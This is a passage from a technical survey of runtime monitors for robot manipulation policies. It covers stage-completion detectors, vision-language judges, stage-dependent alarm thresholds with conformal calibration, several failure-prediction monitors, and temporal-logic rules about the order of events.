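The condition "heated" is unresolved if the record has no entry for the mug's temperature, and contradicted if the entry is "cooled". The system corrects its course if any condition is contradicted or if the environment rejects an action as invalid. It moves on only when every condition is supported, and otherwise continues with the same subgoal.

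The difference between "unknown" and "known to be false" is useful for safety, but this system keeps acting when a condition is unresolved. If no camera shows how far the jar is from the edge, the system could still open the gripper. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the release a separate subgoal and add the distance to the conditions of the subgoal before it.

Zou and colleagues tested the timing of transitions by comparing ProLoop with a version in which the language model inferred completion from the history of actions and observations. People then labelled the subgoals with help from a language model, leaving out those that neither finished nor led to a transition.

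| Method | On time | Delayed | Premature | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model infers completion | 68.70% | 11.94% | 16.08% | 3.29% |
| ProLoop | 98.66% | 1.34% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A transition is delayed if it happens at a later step than the subgoal's completion, and premature if it happens before completion. A transition is missed if the subgoal is completed but the attempt ends without moving to the next subgoal.

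This measurement comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, not from continuous robot control. In ALFWorld, heating a mug takes one command, the environment replies in text, and a fixed program copies the reply into the record. The result is good evidence that the three labels and the rule work when the record is accurate, but it doesn't show how accurate the record would be if it came from cameras, whose view a hand can block. Zou and colleagues also ran 20 trials on a real two-armed robot that chose its actions from four ready-made skills. The robot succeeded in 18, but they didn't measure transition times in these trials.

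Even in text, "none premature" has some uncertainty. The table pools three runs of 134 tasks and gives no counts. If each task had about four subgoals, there would be about 1,600 in total, and finding none premature would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%.

The comparison version still completed 85.1% of its tasks, although 16% of its transitions were premature. Early transitions in ALFWorld evidently often do no lasting harm, perhaps because the system can go back and heat the mug later. A robot can't undo dropping a jar, so the same rate of premature transitions would matter much more in a real kitchen.

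Another test of ProLoop kept the conditions and the record but replaced the trained comparison between them with one made by the language model. Success fell from 96.5% to 86.6%, almost as low as without any progress check. Most of the improvement therefore came from the trained comparison rather than from writing the conditions down, at least with the fairly small language model in this test (Qwen3-14B).

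The record keeps lasting facts, such as an open door, until new information invalidates them, a weakness that ALFWorld is unlikely to expose. If a cabinet door drifted back behind the arm, the record would still list it as open, and the condition would stay supported, until a camera happened to show the change.

### When to question a vision-language model

General vision-language models need no task-specific training, so several groups use them to check whether a stage is complete. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that uses a conventional planner to move between rooms and a VLA to manipulate objects. The robot uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to determine from a camera image when the manipulation is complete and it can drive on.

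Choe and colleagues ask about the state of the world ("there is one soda can in the trash can") rather than about an action ("the robot placed the soda can in the trash can"), because one image can show the can in the bin but not how it got there. Their program sends a question only when the gripper or arm signals that a grasp or release has just happened.

In one run, for example, the robot had to pick up a trash can. A scheduled check at frame 900 sent the model the views from all three cameras. The trash can was visible in the head camera's view, and the model classified the subtask as complete, although the gripper had not closed. The triggered check, at frame 1,020, came after the gripper had closed but stayed slightly open, a sign that it held something. The program then sent the view from the camera on that gripper's wrist, and the model's output was reliable.

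When Choe and colleagues replaced the trigger with a check every ten seconds, the average share of goal conditions that the robot met on 12 tasks fell by 47%, from 0.29 to about 0.16. The VLA alone scored 0.14, so the fixed schedule removed nearly all of the system's advantage. The loss came both from false completions, which made the robot leave early, and from missed completions, which left the VLA in control for too long. They do not report how often either error occurred.

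Asking a judge repeatedly whether a stage is complete is risky because each check is another chance for a false "yes". If the judge wrongly approves an unfinished stage 2% of the time, six independent checks before the stage ends give an 11% chance of moving on too early, compared with 2% for one well-timed check.

A check triggered by release runs after the gripper has opened, so it can keep the robot from closing the door on a badly placed jar but can't prevent a drop. The program also checks only the last state before the robot drives on, so several manipulation steps can run in a row unchecked. If a subtask runs out of time, the program marks it as failed and starts the next one anyway. If the subtask was in fact complete and the check missed it, the robot has only lost time, but if it really failed, the next stage starts with an unmet entry condition.

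One image is not always enough, even when the monitor is asked about a state, because some finished steps look like unfinished ones. The laboratory monitor in the blood-gas tests often reported completion too early when it received a single image, but never when it received six.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses regular checks, but its system, RoboHarness-Zero, gives the VLA the whole task and lets it make the transitions itself. After every 160 movements, or eight seconds, a vision-language model (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the main test) reviews new images and normally lets the policy continue. With Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the policy used most in the paper, the system raises a stall alert after 120 movements without verified progress. The vision-language model may then reword the instruction or, after repeated failures, temporarily take over the arm.

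The robot makes progress in the current phase of the task only if its hand comes at least two centimetres closer to its target than before, or if the model verifies that the phase is complete. Seeing the jar in the gripper confirms the grasp, but progress towards placing it requires new evidence about the shelf. Without this rule, a robot could continue to register progress for holding the jar while the placement had stalled.

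Such checks can catch a skipped step that does not cause harm immediately. In one task, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then stir. On its own, it began stirring while the second piece was still on the counter, but with supervision it completed the task. Shen and colleagues estimate from an audit of 193 failed attempts that errors of order or progress cause 19% of this policy's failures. Supervision raised its success rate from 57.5% to 70.5% on 200 simulated scenes. The supervised policy succeeded in five of the nine scenes where the policy alone had failed through such an error. Repeating the original instruction every eight seconds, with no judge, gave a success rate of 56.5%.

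Checking every eight seconds is too slow for most dangers around the jar. A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so it would usually pass the commitment point at the door between two checks. More frequent checks would slow the system further. It already sends 71 requests in an average attempt, which contains only 57 seconds of robot motion, and it spends 87% of its running time waiting for the answers. A simulator can be paused during these waits, but on a real robot the door would keep swinging.

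### How often a judge approves a failure

The gains in task success suggest that these judges are useful, but a designer of a transition check also needs to know how often they approve an incomplete stage. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EVO-WAM*, measured something close to this for a judge of generated videos. Their robot policy generates a video of itself doing a new task and the movements that should produce it. A vision-language model picks out the videos that show success, and the policy then trains on them.

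The judge first describes the objects and the gripper without receiving the task, so that the desired outcome can't influence the description. It then receives the goal and checks four things: whether the goal is met, whether the gripper has let go where necessary, whether the objects have stayed the same, and whether the robot's shape is still plausible. An uncertain answer to any of these prevents acceptance. After the first acceptance, the program repeats the whole assessment twice on the same images, and at least two of the three assessments must result in acceptance.

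To test the judge, Zhou and colleagues ran the movements from 700 generated attempts in a simulator. Of these attempts, 208 succeeded and 492 failed.

| Check | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Share of accepted attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with three votes | 12.8% | 64.4% | 68.0% |
| The same, plus a check of the movements | 3.0% | 44.2% | 86.0% |

The movement check uses a second network to infer the robot's movements from the video and compare them with those the policy generated. Adding this check cut false acceptances from 63 to 15, but the combined test rejected more than half of the successful attempts.

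The 12.8% comes from a judge that watches generated videos, so it could be too high or too low for a judge that watches a real robot. It could be too high because an attempt can count as a false acceptance even when the judge is right about the video. In one example, the video shows a stapler landing on a scale, but when the simulator carried out the movements, the gripper never picked the stapler up. The figure could be too low because a real camera image can contain glare or a hand in front of the jar. It is best read as a warning that careful questions and three votes don't make false completions negligible.

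The share of approvals that are correct also depends on when the program queries the judge. In this sample, 30% of the attempts had succeeded. If a live monitor queried the same judge early, when only 10% of stages were complete, the judge would approve 6.4% of all cases correctly and 11.5% wrongly, so almost two thirds of its approvals would be premature. This is another reason to wait for a grasp or release before querying the judge.

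Repeated votes help less than they seem to. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts an unfinished stage in 10% of assessments, independently each time. In the procedure above, the first acceptance counts as one vote, so at least one of the two repeats has to agree, which happens 19% of the time. The chance of a confirmed false acceptance at a single moment is then 0.10 × 0.19 = 1.9%. But the program checks several moments in the video until it finds an acceptance. With five moments, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 41%, and the chance of a confirmed one is about 8%. Votes on the same images are also unlikely to be independent, like force readings taken milliseconds apart, so a vote on an image from another camera would probably add more.

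A model that predicts progress or reward needs the same kind of measurement, because its score can pass the threshold too early even when its average error is small. For example, a progress estimate that is 0.05 too high reads 0.95 when the true progress is 0.90. If the threshold is 0.95 and the fingers open during the last tenth of the stage, the stage is marked complete before they start to open. A more useful measure than average error is the share of unfinished stages in which the score ever passes the threshold. SeqVLA does not report this share, so its task success is only indirect evidence of how well its detector works.

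### Complete but unsafe

A detector that never marked an unfinished stage as complete could still allow a dangerous transition. For example, the jar that stands over the shelf's edge is inside the cabinet and touches the shelf, so a detector may well report that the placement is complete, even though the jar stays up only because the hand steadies it.

More demonstrations of the usual kind would not teach a network to check whether it is safe to proceed. Careful demonstrators nearly always meet a stage's completion condition and the next stage's entry condition at the same time, for example by putting the jar down well away from the edge. The recordings therefore contain unfinished states and safe finished states, but hardly any unsafe finished states. A network that learns only "finished" fits these data as well as one that learns "finished and safe to proceed", so training does not favour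 the second.

On the SafeStage tasks with a hazard in the final state, 84% of successes were unsafe, and a perfect detector of task success would have approved all of them. The unsafe share would be lower in ordinary work, but better detection of success wouldn't reduce it.

SeqVLA also predicts completion from the same internal features it uses to generate movements, which is a problem. If those features misrepresent where the shelf ends, the policy puts the jar in the wrong place and the detector is likely to report the stage as complete. An independent sensor or a separate model is less likely to make the same error.

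Designers can define "complete" to include the conditions that make the next stage safe. The labels in SeqVLA require the object to be in the container and the gripper to be open and clear of the container before the arm moves away. Zhou and colleagues go further in a task with two toy ducks, where the second step counts as complete only if the first duck is still in its bowl. ProLoop's list of conditions could include "the jar's centre is at least four centimetres from the edge" as easily as "the jar is on the shelf". If the list includes every entry condition of the next stage, "complete" means "safe to proceed" with respect to the hazards people have thought of.

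There is some evidence that explicit conditions help. In IS-Bench, listing them doubled GPT-4o's rate of safe success, but asking it to find the risks itself did not. IS-Bench tested planning rather than image judgment, but the result supports asking "is any part of the base over the edge?" instead of "is it safe to continue?"

A trained detector needs examples of the listed cases in its training data. Someone could set the jar down at the edge, at a slant or against the door, record each scene, and label it as not ready. A simulator can produce thousands of such scenes without breaking anything. The detector then has to learn where the edge is, because the arm's motion no longer predicts the label.

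This reply covers only the hazards that someone has listed and that a sensor can reveal. It also makes the robot slower to move on. If a detector correctly confirms each true condition 98% of the time, independently, it confirms every condition in 90% of safe states when there are five conditions and in 82% when there are ten. In the remaining cases, the robot waits or looks again although nothing is wrong. This delay is usually acceptable before a release but may not be when the hand is already pulling a door against its stop.

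The tests of SeqVLA, ProLoop and the release-triggered checks don't include completed states deliberately made hazardous, so it is still unclear how well such detectors would reject them. This would be easy to test directly by placing the jar at various distances from the edge, keeping the gripper closed, and recording how often the detector approves the release at each distance.

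## Alarms whose threshold depends on the stage

While a completion detector recognises the end of a stage, other monitors check for problems during it. At each reading they compute a score, such as how unusual the camera image or planned movement is, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. What counts as unusual depends on the stage. A steady pull of ten newtons on the wrist is normal while the hand opens a door, but while the arm carries a jar through free air it probably means something has caught.

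### One threshold for the whole task

Suppose that in successful runs 80% of a monitor's readings come from free motion and 20% from contact. With a single threshold, 1% of the free-motion readings and 21% of the contact readings cause a false alarm. The overall rate is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 21% = 0.8% + 4.2% = 5%.

Contact produces 84% of the false alarms, but a designer who checks only the overall rate would miss this because 5% looks acceptable. At 20 readings a second, a 20-second run produces about 20 false alarms, 17 of them in the four seconds of contact. Operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm while the jar is touching the shelf, which is when they need it.

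The same threshold is too lenient in free motion. Assume that the scores in each stage follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero in free motion, and that a slipping jar raises the score by 2 in either stage. The false-alarm rates above then place the threshold at 2.33 and the average contact score at 1.52. Separate thresholds of 1.64 in free motion and 3.16 in contact would give each stage a false-alarm rate of 5%.

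| Share of readings that raise an alarm | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Free motion, nothing wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Contact, nothing wrong | 21% | 5% |
| Free motion, jar slipping | 37% | 64% |
| Contact, jar slipping | 88% | 64% |

The separate thresholds catch more slips in free motion and fewer in contact, so they shift the monitor's sensitivity between stages without making the score more informative. A designer also may not want the same false-alarm rate in every stage. Just before the gripper opens, a false alarm wastes a second but a missed alarm loses the jar, so a false-alarm rate of 10% or more may be reasonable there. A pooled threshold doesn't let the designer set that stage's rate separately.

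Stage-dependent alarms predate VLAs. Park and Kemp built a monitor whose thresholds depend on the robot's progress through its task. Yasar and Alemzadeh's monitor for surgical robots first recognises the current gesture and then applies a detector for that gesture, so it can change both what it measures and its threshold from one gesture to the next.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

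The rates so far are per reading, but what matters in use is how often the monitor interrupts a run that was going well. Conformal calibration limits this rate using examples alone, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the scores. Römer, Kobras and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), set out a version for whole rollouts:

1. Collect *M* successful rollouts.
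2. Record the highest score that each one reaches.
3. Sort these *M* values from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate δ, and use the *k*-th value as the threshold, where *k* = (*M* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same source as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *M* + 1 places in the ranking. With 19 rollouts and δ = 5%, *k* is 19, so the threshold is the highest score seen in calibration. The new rollout exceeds it only by ranking first out of 20, which happens 5% of the time. With 50 rollouts, *k* is 49, and the chance of exceeding the threshold is 2 in 51, or 3.9%.

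The probability that a new successful rollout ever triggers an alarm is then guaranteed to be at most δ. This guarantee doesn't cover failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar bound on missed failures would require examples of failure, which are often dangerous or expensive to collect.

Small samples weaken the guarantee in two ways. With fewer than 19 successes, no threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5% or less, and with ten the tightest possible bound is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a designer who calibrates on 19 successful rollouts still has a 13.5% chance of getting a monitor whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

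### Thresholds that follow the clock or the stage

A pooled threshold is a flat line. Many recent monitors use one that changes with the time since the start of the run:

γ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + *k* · *s*(*t*).

Here μ(*t*) is the average score at time *t* in one part of the successful rollouts, and *s*(*t*) lets the margin vary over time. The designer uses the remaining rollouts to choose *k* so that enough of them stay below the line throughout. This method, called functional conformal prediction, keeps the guarantee for the whole run.

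Time is only a rough guide to the stage, though. Suppose the jar touches the shelf between the 12th and 14th seconds in most calibration runs, so the threshold is high then and low afterwards. If a stiff door delays the robot by three seconds, ordinary contact happens under the low threshold and raises a false alarm. If the jar slips at the 13th second, while still in free air, the monitor may miss it because the threshold is high. Including enough slow runs in the calibration set keeps false alarms within the bound, but it requires a larger margin, so the monitor misses more failures.

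Setting a separate threshold for each stage avoids the problem but requires more data. If each of five stages has a 5% false-alarm rate, up to 25% of good runs could be interrupted. To keep the total at 5%, the designer can allow 1% per stage, which takes at least 99 successful runs. A stage that occurs only occasionally needs far more runs. If a cup blocks the shelf in one run out of twenty, it takes about 2,000 runs to collect 99 examples of moving the cup.

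There is a cheaper way. For each stage, compute the average score *m* and its typical spread *s* from one set of successful runs, and replace every score by

*z* = (score − *m*) / *s*,

using the values for the current stage. Then calibrate a single threshold on the highest *z* in each run of a second set. Nineteen runs in the second set are enough for a 5% bound on the whole task, while the raw score that triggers an alarm still differs from stage to stage. What this gives up is a separate guarantee for each stage. If the scores in one stage have unusually long tails, most of the false alarms can again fall there.

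### Wrong labels and changed conditions

Both methods need a stage label, which in practice comes from a recogniser like those described earlier. The bound on false alarms can still hold despite labelling errors if the same recogniser labels the calibration runs and the live ones, because the calibration scores then already include the effect of its usual mistakes. The bound fails if people labelled the calibration runs and a program labels the live ones.

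Wrong stage labels make the monitor perform worse, even when the bound holds. In the bell-curve example, applying the contact threshold in free motion cuts the share of slip readings that raise an alarm from 64% to 12%. Applying the free-motion threshold in contact raises alarms on 45% of normal readings.

A stage-specific monitor can miss a premature transition because the mistake itself can change which threshold applies. Suppose the policy opens the gripper while the jar is still in the air. A recogniser that relies on the gripper will label the stage "release", and the monitor will then use the release threshold, which permits an opening gripper. Stage-specific thresholds test whether the robot is behaving normally for its stage, not whether it should be in that stage. To check that, the monitor also needs the entry condition or a rule about the order of events.

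All three kinds of threshold become unreliable when conditions change. A heavier jar, a stiffer hinge or a retrained policy can shift the scores in every stage, and the calibration does not detect the shift. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions restores the guarantee, but someone has to notice that recalibration is needed.

### Sentinel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that runs two detectors side by side. Sentinel works with diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action chunk step by step, so the same image can lead to different chunks.

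The first detector measures whether the policy's plans stay consistent. At each decision it samples a batch of possible chunks and computes a statistical distance *D* between this batch and the previous one where they overlap in time. It compares whole batches because two single chunks can differ by chance, for example when passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are both good plans. When the policy behaves erratically, the mix of plans changes from one decision to the next.

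The detector adds up these distances over the run,

η = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ,

and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals that successful runs had reached by their end.

A running total reacts to a policy that is constantly slightly inconsistent, which a test of single readings would miss. But it makes the monitor less sensitive early in a run. Suppose successful runs gather four points a second for 20 seconds and the threshold is 100. After two seconds, a burst of erratic movement has to add 92 points to cause an alarm, but after 19 seconds 24 points are enough. In the jar task, the monitor would be less sensitive at the cabinet door than near the end, regardless of how dangerous each stage is.

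The second detector is a vision-language model that classifies the run as fine or failing, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is meant for policies that move smoothly towards the wrong result or stop making progress. In the tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for a falling jar. When given single images instead of video, the model flagged every run in one test as a failure, including the successful ones.

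An alarm from either detector stops the robot. In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, the consistency detector caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. In tests dominated by smooth but wrong behaviour, it caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms.

On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could still be about 74%. The ten successes used to set the threshold are also too few to bound the false-alarm rate at 5%.

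The alarm in the chair task came after 9.6 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them. They don't report how much time was left before any harm, so we can't tell whether the alarm would have come early enough to stop an arm before its commitment point.

### FIPER

FIPER, a monitor built by Römer and colleagues, is designed to warn earlier by combining two signs of trouble. One is that the robot's situation is unfamiliar. To measure this, FIPER feeds the policy's internal image features to two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's outputs. Their outputs are similar on input that resembles those runs and differ more on unfamiliar input, so FIPER uses the size of the difference as its unfamiliarity score.

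The other sign is that the policy's planned movements are scattered. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, divides the space around the hand into cells, and counts how many samples fall into each cell at each future moment. If a share *p* of the samples falls into a given cell, the entropy for that moment is

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over all occupied cells. FIPER then adds up the values over the chunk.

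With 16 samples, the entropy is zero bits if all fall into one cell, one bit if half go to the left of the jar and half to the right, and four bits if each lands in a different cell. Two groups are normal when demonstrators used both routes, whereas 16 different cells suggest that the policy has no clear plan. A simple measure of spread could still be highest for the two groups, because they are far apart.

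FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. An unusual image or a moment of scattered planning does not trigger an alarm on its own.

Römer and colleagues tested this on three simulated and two real tasks, and in some runs they deliberately changed the objects or starting positions. They compared a constant threshold, a time-varying band like the one described above, and a simpler time-varying threshold set separately for each moment. The guarantee covers the first two but not the third. The results are averages over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

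| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs stopped | Average time of detection, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Each moment separately | 92% | 35% | 30% |

The 92% that Römer and colleagues emphasise therefore comes from the threshold without a guarantee, which also stopped more than a third of the good runs. If one run in ten fails, this threshold would raise 92 correct alarms and 315 false ones in 1,000 runs. That many false alarms might be tolerable if an alarm only makes the robot pause and look again, but not if it calls a person.

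Even the two thresholds with guarantees stopped far more successful runs than the average target of 5.5%, most likely because some test runs succeeded under changed conditions that were absent from the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues also used the same successes to train the first score and to calibrate it, and they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate sets. Each real task had ten successes, which is enough to support the 10% target but none of the tighter ones.

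Across the five tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for Sentinel's consistency detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. FIPER's score ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the methods would probably score lower on new tasks.

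They also tested a running total like Sentinel's, which detected failures much later than the sliding window did. They conclude that the total detects failed runs mainly because those runs last longer, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about a total that grows with time.

### Putting the stage into the score

An alarm can also adjust the score for the stage, rather than the threshold. If a score of 3 is equally unusual in every stage, one threshold is enough.

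The monitor in *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) outlines the objects in the camera image, represents each as a set of points, and estimates how likely their movement is, given the task and the state of the robot's joints and gripper. The score is the negative logarithm of that likelihood, so less likely movement scores higher. A jar standing still on the counter scores low while the hand approaches but high once the hand has closed and risen, even though no program identifies the stage. Zhou and colleagues also train the monitor to keep its scores steady over a normal run, and then use one fixed threshold per task.

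The tests used simulated tasks with three kinds of inserted fault and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a faulty moment scores higher than a normal one.

| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Arm moves to the wrong compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| The same, without the robot's state | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
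| GPT-5, one image a second | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The second row is the most useful for stage hazards. Without the robot's state, the monitor could hardly detect a gripper that had failed to close, because the object was where it should be. On a real arm the monitor responded within 100 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels two centimetres. But the tests on the real arm were demonstrations of a few situations and did not measure error rates. AUC also doesn't test the threshold, which Zhou and colleagues set from human demonstrations. A policy may move less smoothly than the people it learned from, and the bound on false alarms would not then apply.

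*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of the run to detect failures. The paper's example is an object lying on a table, which is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after a lift, and correct after a placement. One network, a world model, predicts the image features that should follow from the policy's next action chunk. A second network takes the sequence of predictions so far and outputs a failure score. It learns only from whether each run eventually succeeded, so nobody has to label stages or the moment when the run went wrong. However, training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the harmless beginning.

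Zhang and colleagues compared it with two earlier monitors on tasks of increasing length. By their account, FAIL-Detect learns only from successes and scores how far the policy's observations and predicted actions depart from them, while SAFE learns from successes and failures, using the internal features of the VLA it monitors. They gave all three monitors thresholds that vary with time. The figures are balanced accuracies.

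| Test | Average steps in a successful run | FAIL-Detect | SAFE | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

All three did worst or close to worst on the longer tasks. One plausible reason is that the step number is a poorer guide to the stage in longer tasks, but the decline could just as well be because those tasks are harder. Foresight's lead over SAFE on BEHAVIOR-1K is also smaller than it looks, at only 0.76 to 0.72 by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the target false-alarm rate that gave each method its best accuracy. For Foresight on BEHAVIOR-1K, this was 20% of successful runs.

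The monitor may not work on a different policy. A version trained on one policy's runs on a real arm reached an AUC of only 0.56 on runs by π0.5, barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes missed an object and came back for it later, and that the monitor classified these recoveries as failures because its training data contained none. Adding a stage label would not fix this, because a recovery goes through the stages in an unusual order.

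*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) predicts the stage explicitly. Its network takes eight recent sets of camera images and the instruction, and outputs the current stage, the probability of a failure and the probability that the task is complete. After training on 100 labelled runs of four tasks, it identified the stage correctly for 93.6% of readings, and its average precision for failures was 0.72. Recognising the stage evidently takes fewer examples than recognising a failure. With 52 labelled runs, stage accuracy was still 93.1%, but average precision for failures fell to 0.46.

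In 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels into a box, the network detected 15 of the 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. There were no false recoveries, though the true rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials. Processing each reading took about a fifth of a second.

The training of these monitors and their thresholds compare as follows.

| Monitor | Score learned from | Information about the stage | Threshold |
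|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | No training of its own | None in the consistency score | One per task |
| FIPER | Successes | None | Constant or following the clock |
| FAIL-Detect | Successes | None | Following the clock |
| SAFE | Successes and failures | Indirect, from the policy's features | Following the clock |
| RC-NF | Demonstrations | Indirect, from the robot's state | One per task |
| Foresight | Successes and failures | Indirect, from the run so far | Following the clock |
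| RoboMonitor | Labelled stages, failures and completions | Named stage | No conformal calibration yet |

None of the seven calibrates a threshold for each stage. RoboMonitor's stage output could be used to select one, but its stages are coarse. Reel packing has only picking, handing over and placing, so a release falls within "placing". The stage label also has to be steady, because every false switch would change the threshold. Ajith and colleagues trained their network to give consistent labels in overlapping stretches of video, but with 100 labelled runs it still switched wrongly at 3.2% of readings. Requiring a new label to last for two or three readings would remove many of these switches but delay the correct threshold by up to half a second.

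### Predicting failure is not detecting danger

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) divides runtime monitors into those that check explicit logical rules and those that define errors implicitly. Most of the monitors above belong to the second group. They count a failed task or a departure from the usual course of a run as an error, but neither is the same as danger.

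In SafeVLA-Bench, 22% of successful rollouts and 58% of failed ones broke a safety rule. If a policy with these violation rates succeeds in 80% of its runs, 17.6% of all runs are unsafe successes and 11.6% are unsafe failures. A monitor that predicted task failure perfectly would miss 60% of the unsafe runs, and 42% of its alarms would be for runs that failed without breaking any rule.

Calibrating on successful runs makes this worse, because the limit on alarms applies to unsafe successes as well as safe ones. If 22% of the calibration runs are unsafe successes and the threshold allows alarms in only 5% of successes, the monitor can stop at most 5 of every 22 unsafe successes, even if its score ranks every unsafe run above every safe one.

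A designer can correct this by removing runs with a safety violation before calibrating. The bound then applies to runs that were successful and safe, and the unsafe runs no longer affect the threshold. Someone has to review the runs to find the violations, but 19 or 50 videos are manageable. The score must also respond to the hazard. If a policy topples a bottle while moving the coffee can under it, the image may still be familiar and the plan clear, and FIPER would then probably not raise an alarm.

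### Reactions to danger inside a policy

SAFE reads a policy's internal features. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) tested whether such features change when danger develops, using three VLAs, each in two trained versions. The models received about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, for example by dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire. They saw one frame at a time, always with the instruction to complete the household task, and did not control anything.

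For each layer they computed how much its output changed between frames about a tenth of a second apart, and compared this with the changes in calm frames from early in the videos. If δ is the change in one feature, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that feature's changes in calm frames, the score is essentially

*Q* = √ Σ ((δ − μ) / σ)²,

summed over all features of the layer. In all six versions and both sets of videos, *Q* rose in the vision and language layers as the harm approached, and peaked when it became visible. The layers that generate movements reacted less.

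Most of the models' reaction near the harm seems to be a reaction to visible change. A falling mug moves quickly and changes the picture, so Vo and Phung added controls. When they compared frames from the same second of each video, the rise before the harm disappeared in one set of videos, though the peak at the moment of harm remained. In the other set the rise persisted. Controlling for the movement of objects and for changes in appearance cut the difference in the vision and language layers to about a third of its original size. The remaining third could be a response to danger that the models don't act on, or to kinds of change that the controls did not capture.

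Vo and Phung also reconstructed the scenes in a simulator to test whether each model's first movement brought the gripper closer to the harm. In most settings it did. This doesn't show that the models ignore danger, because the harm often happens at the object the robot is handling, and Vo and Phung did not measure the direction of movement in calm frames for comparison.

The results suggest that a monitor should read the vision and language layers instead of the action layers, with a separate baseline for each stage. The image changes quickly when a jar touches down on a shelf, even if nothing is wrong, so a baseline from frames with little motion would probably cause many false alarms during contact, as a pooled threshold does. HazardArena's paired scenes would allow a cleaner test, because a layer that reacted more strongly to the harmful scene than to its safe twin at the same stage would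 be responding to more than motion.

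## Rules about the order of events, checked during execution

A monitor that scores how unusual a run is can miss a premature release, because the fingers open as they do in every demonstration, just two seconds too early. A monitor with an explicit rule, such as "do not release the jar until it is inside", would catch the error if it could reliably detect whether the jar is inside. Most evidence on such rules comes from simulators, which provide this information without error.

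### Writing a rule

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a notation for rules about the order of events. A trace is a sequence of readings, each listing the statements true at that moment, such as "the door is open". A rule combines these statements with "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □ (always) | true at every reading | □(the hand reaches in → the door is open) |
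| ◇ (eventually) | true now or at some later reading | □(the hand releases the jar → ◇ the jar stands still) |
| U (until) | the second statement becomes true at some point, and the first holds at every reading before that | □(the jar starts to enter → (not released U inside)) |
| ○ (next) | true at the next reading | □(a jar goes in → ○(no other jar goes in U the shelf is clear)) |

The arrow means "if … then". All four examples are based on rules in SafeManip, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues. SafeManip's version of the last one is about an occupied microwave. Without "next" in the last example, the first jar's own arrival would count as a forbidden insertion.

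"Until" is often too strict for safety. It requires the jar to get inside eventually, so a robot that stops in the doorway and is still holding the jar when the recording ends would break the rule without endangering anything. A variant called weak until, written W, drops that requirement. *MANIGUARD*, the other large benchmark of this kind, uses weak until to require that a jar with a hinged lid stay on the table unless and until it is closed. A robot that never touches the jar satisfies this rule.

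"Eventually" causes a different problem for a program that checks rules during execution. A rolling jar might still come to rest at the next reading, so nothing that happens before the end of the run can prove a violation. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor with three verdicts, satisfied, violated and undecided. The monitor may return satisfied or violated only when no continuation of the run could change that verdict, so for the rolling jar it would return undecided for the whole run. Huang and colleagues therefore add a deadline, requiring the object to settle within 100 readings, or five seconds.

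### From a rule to an automaton

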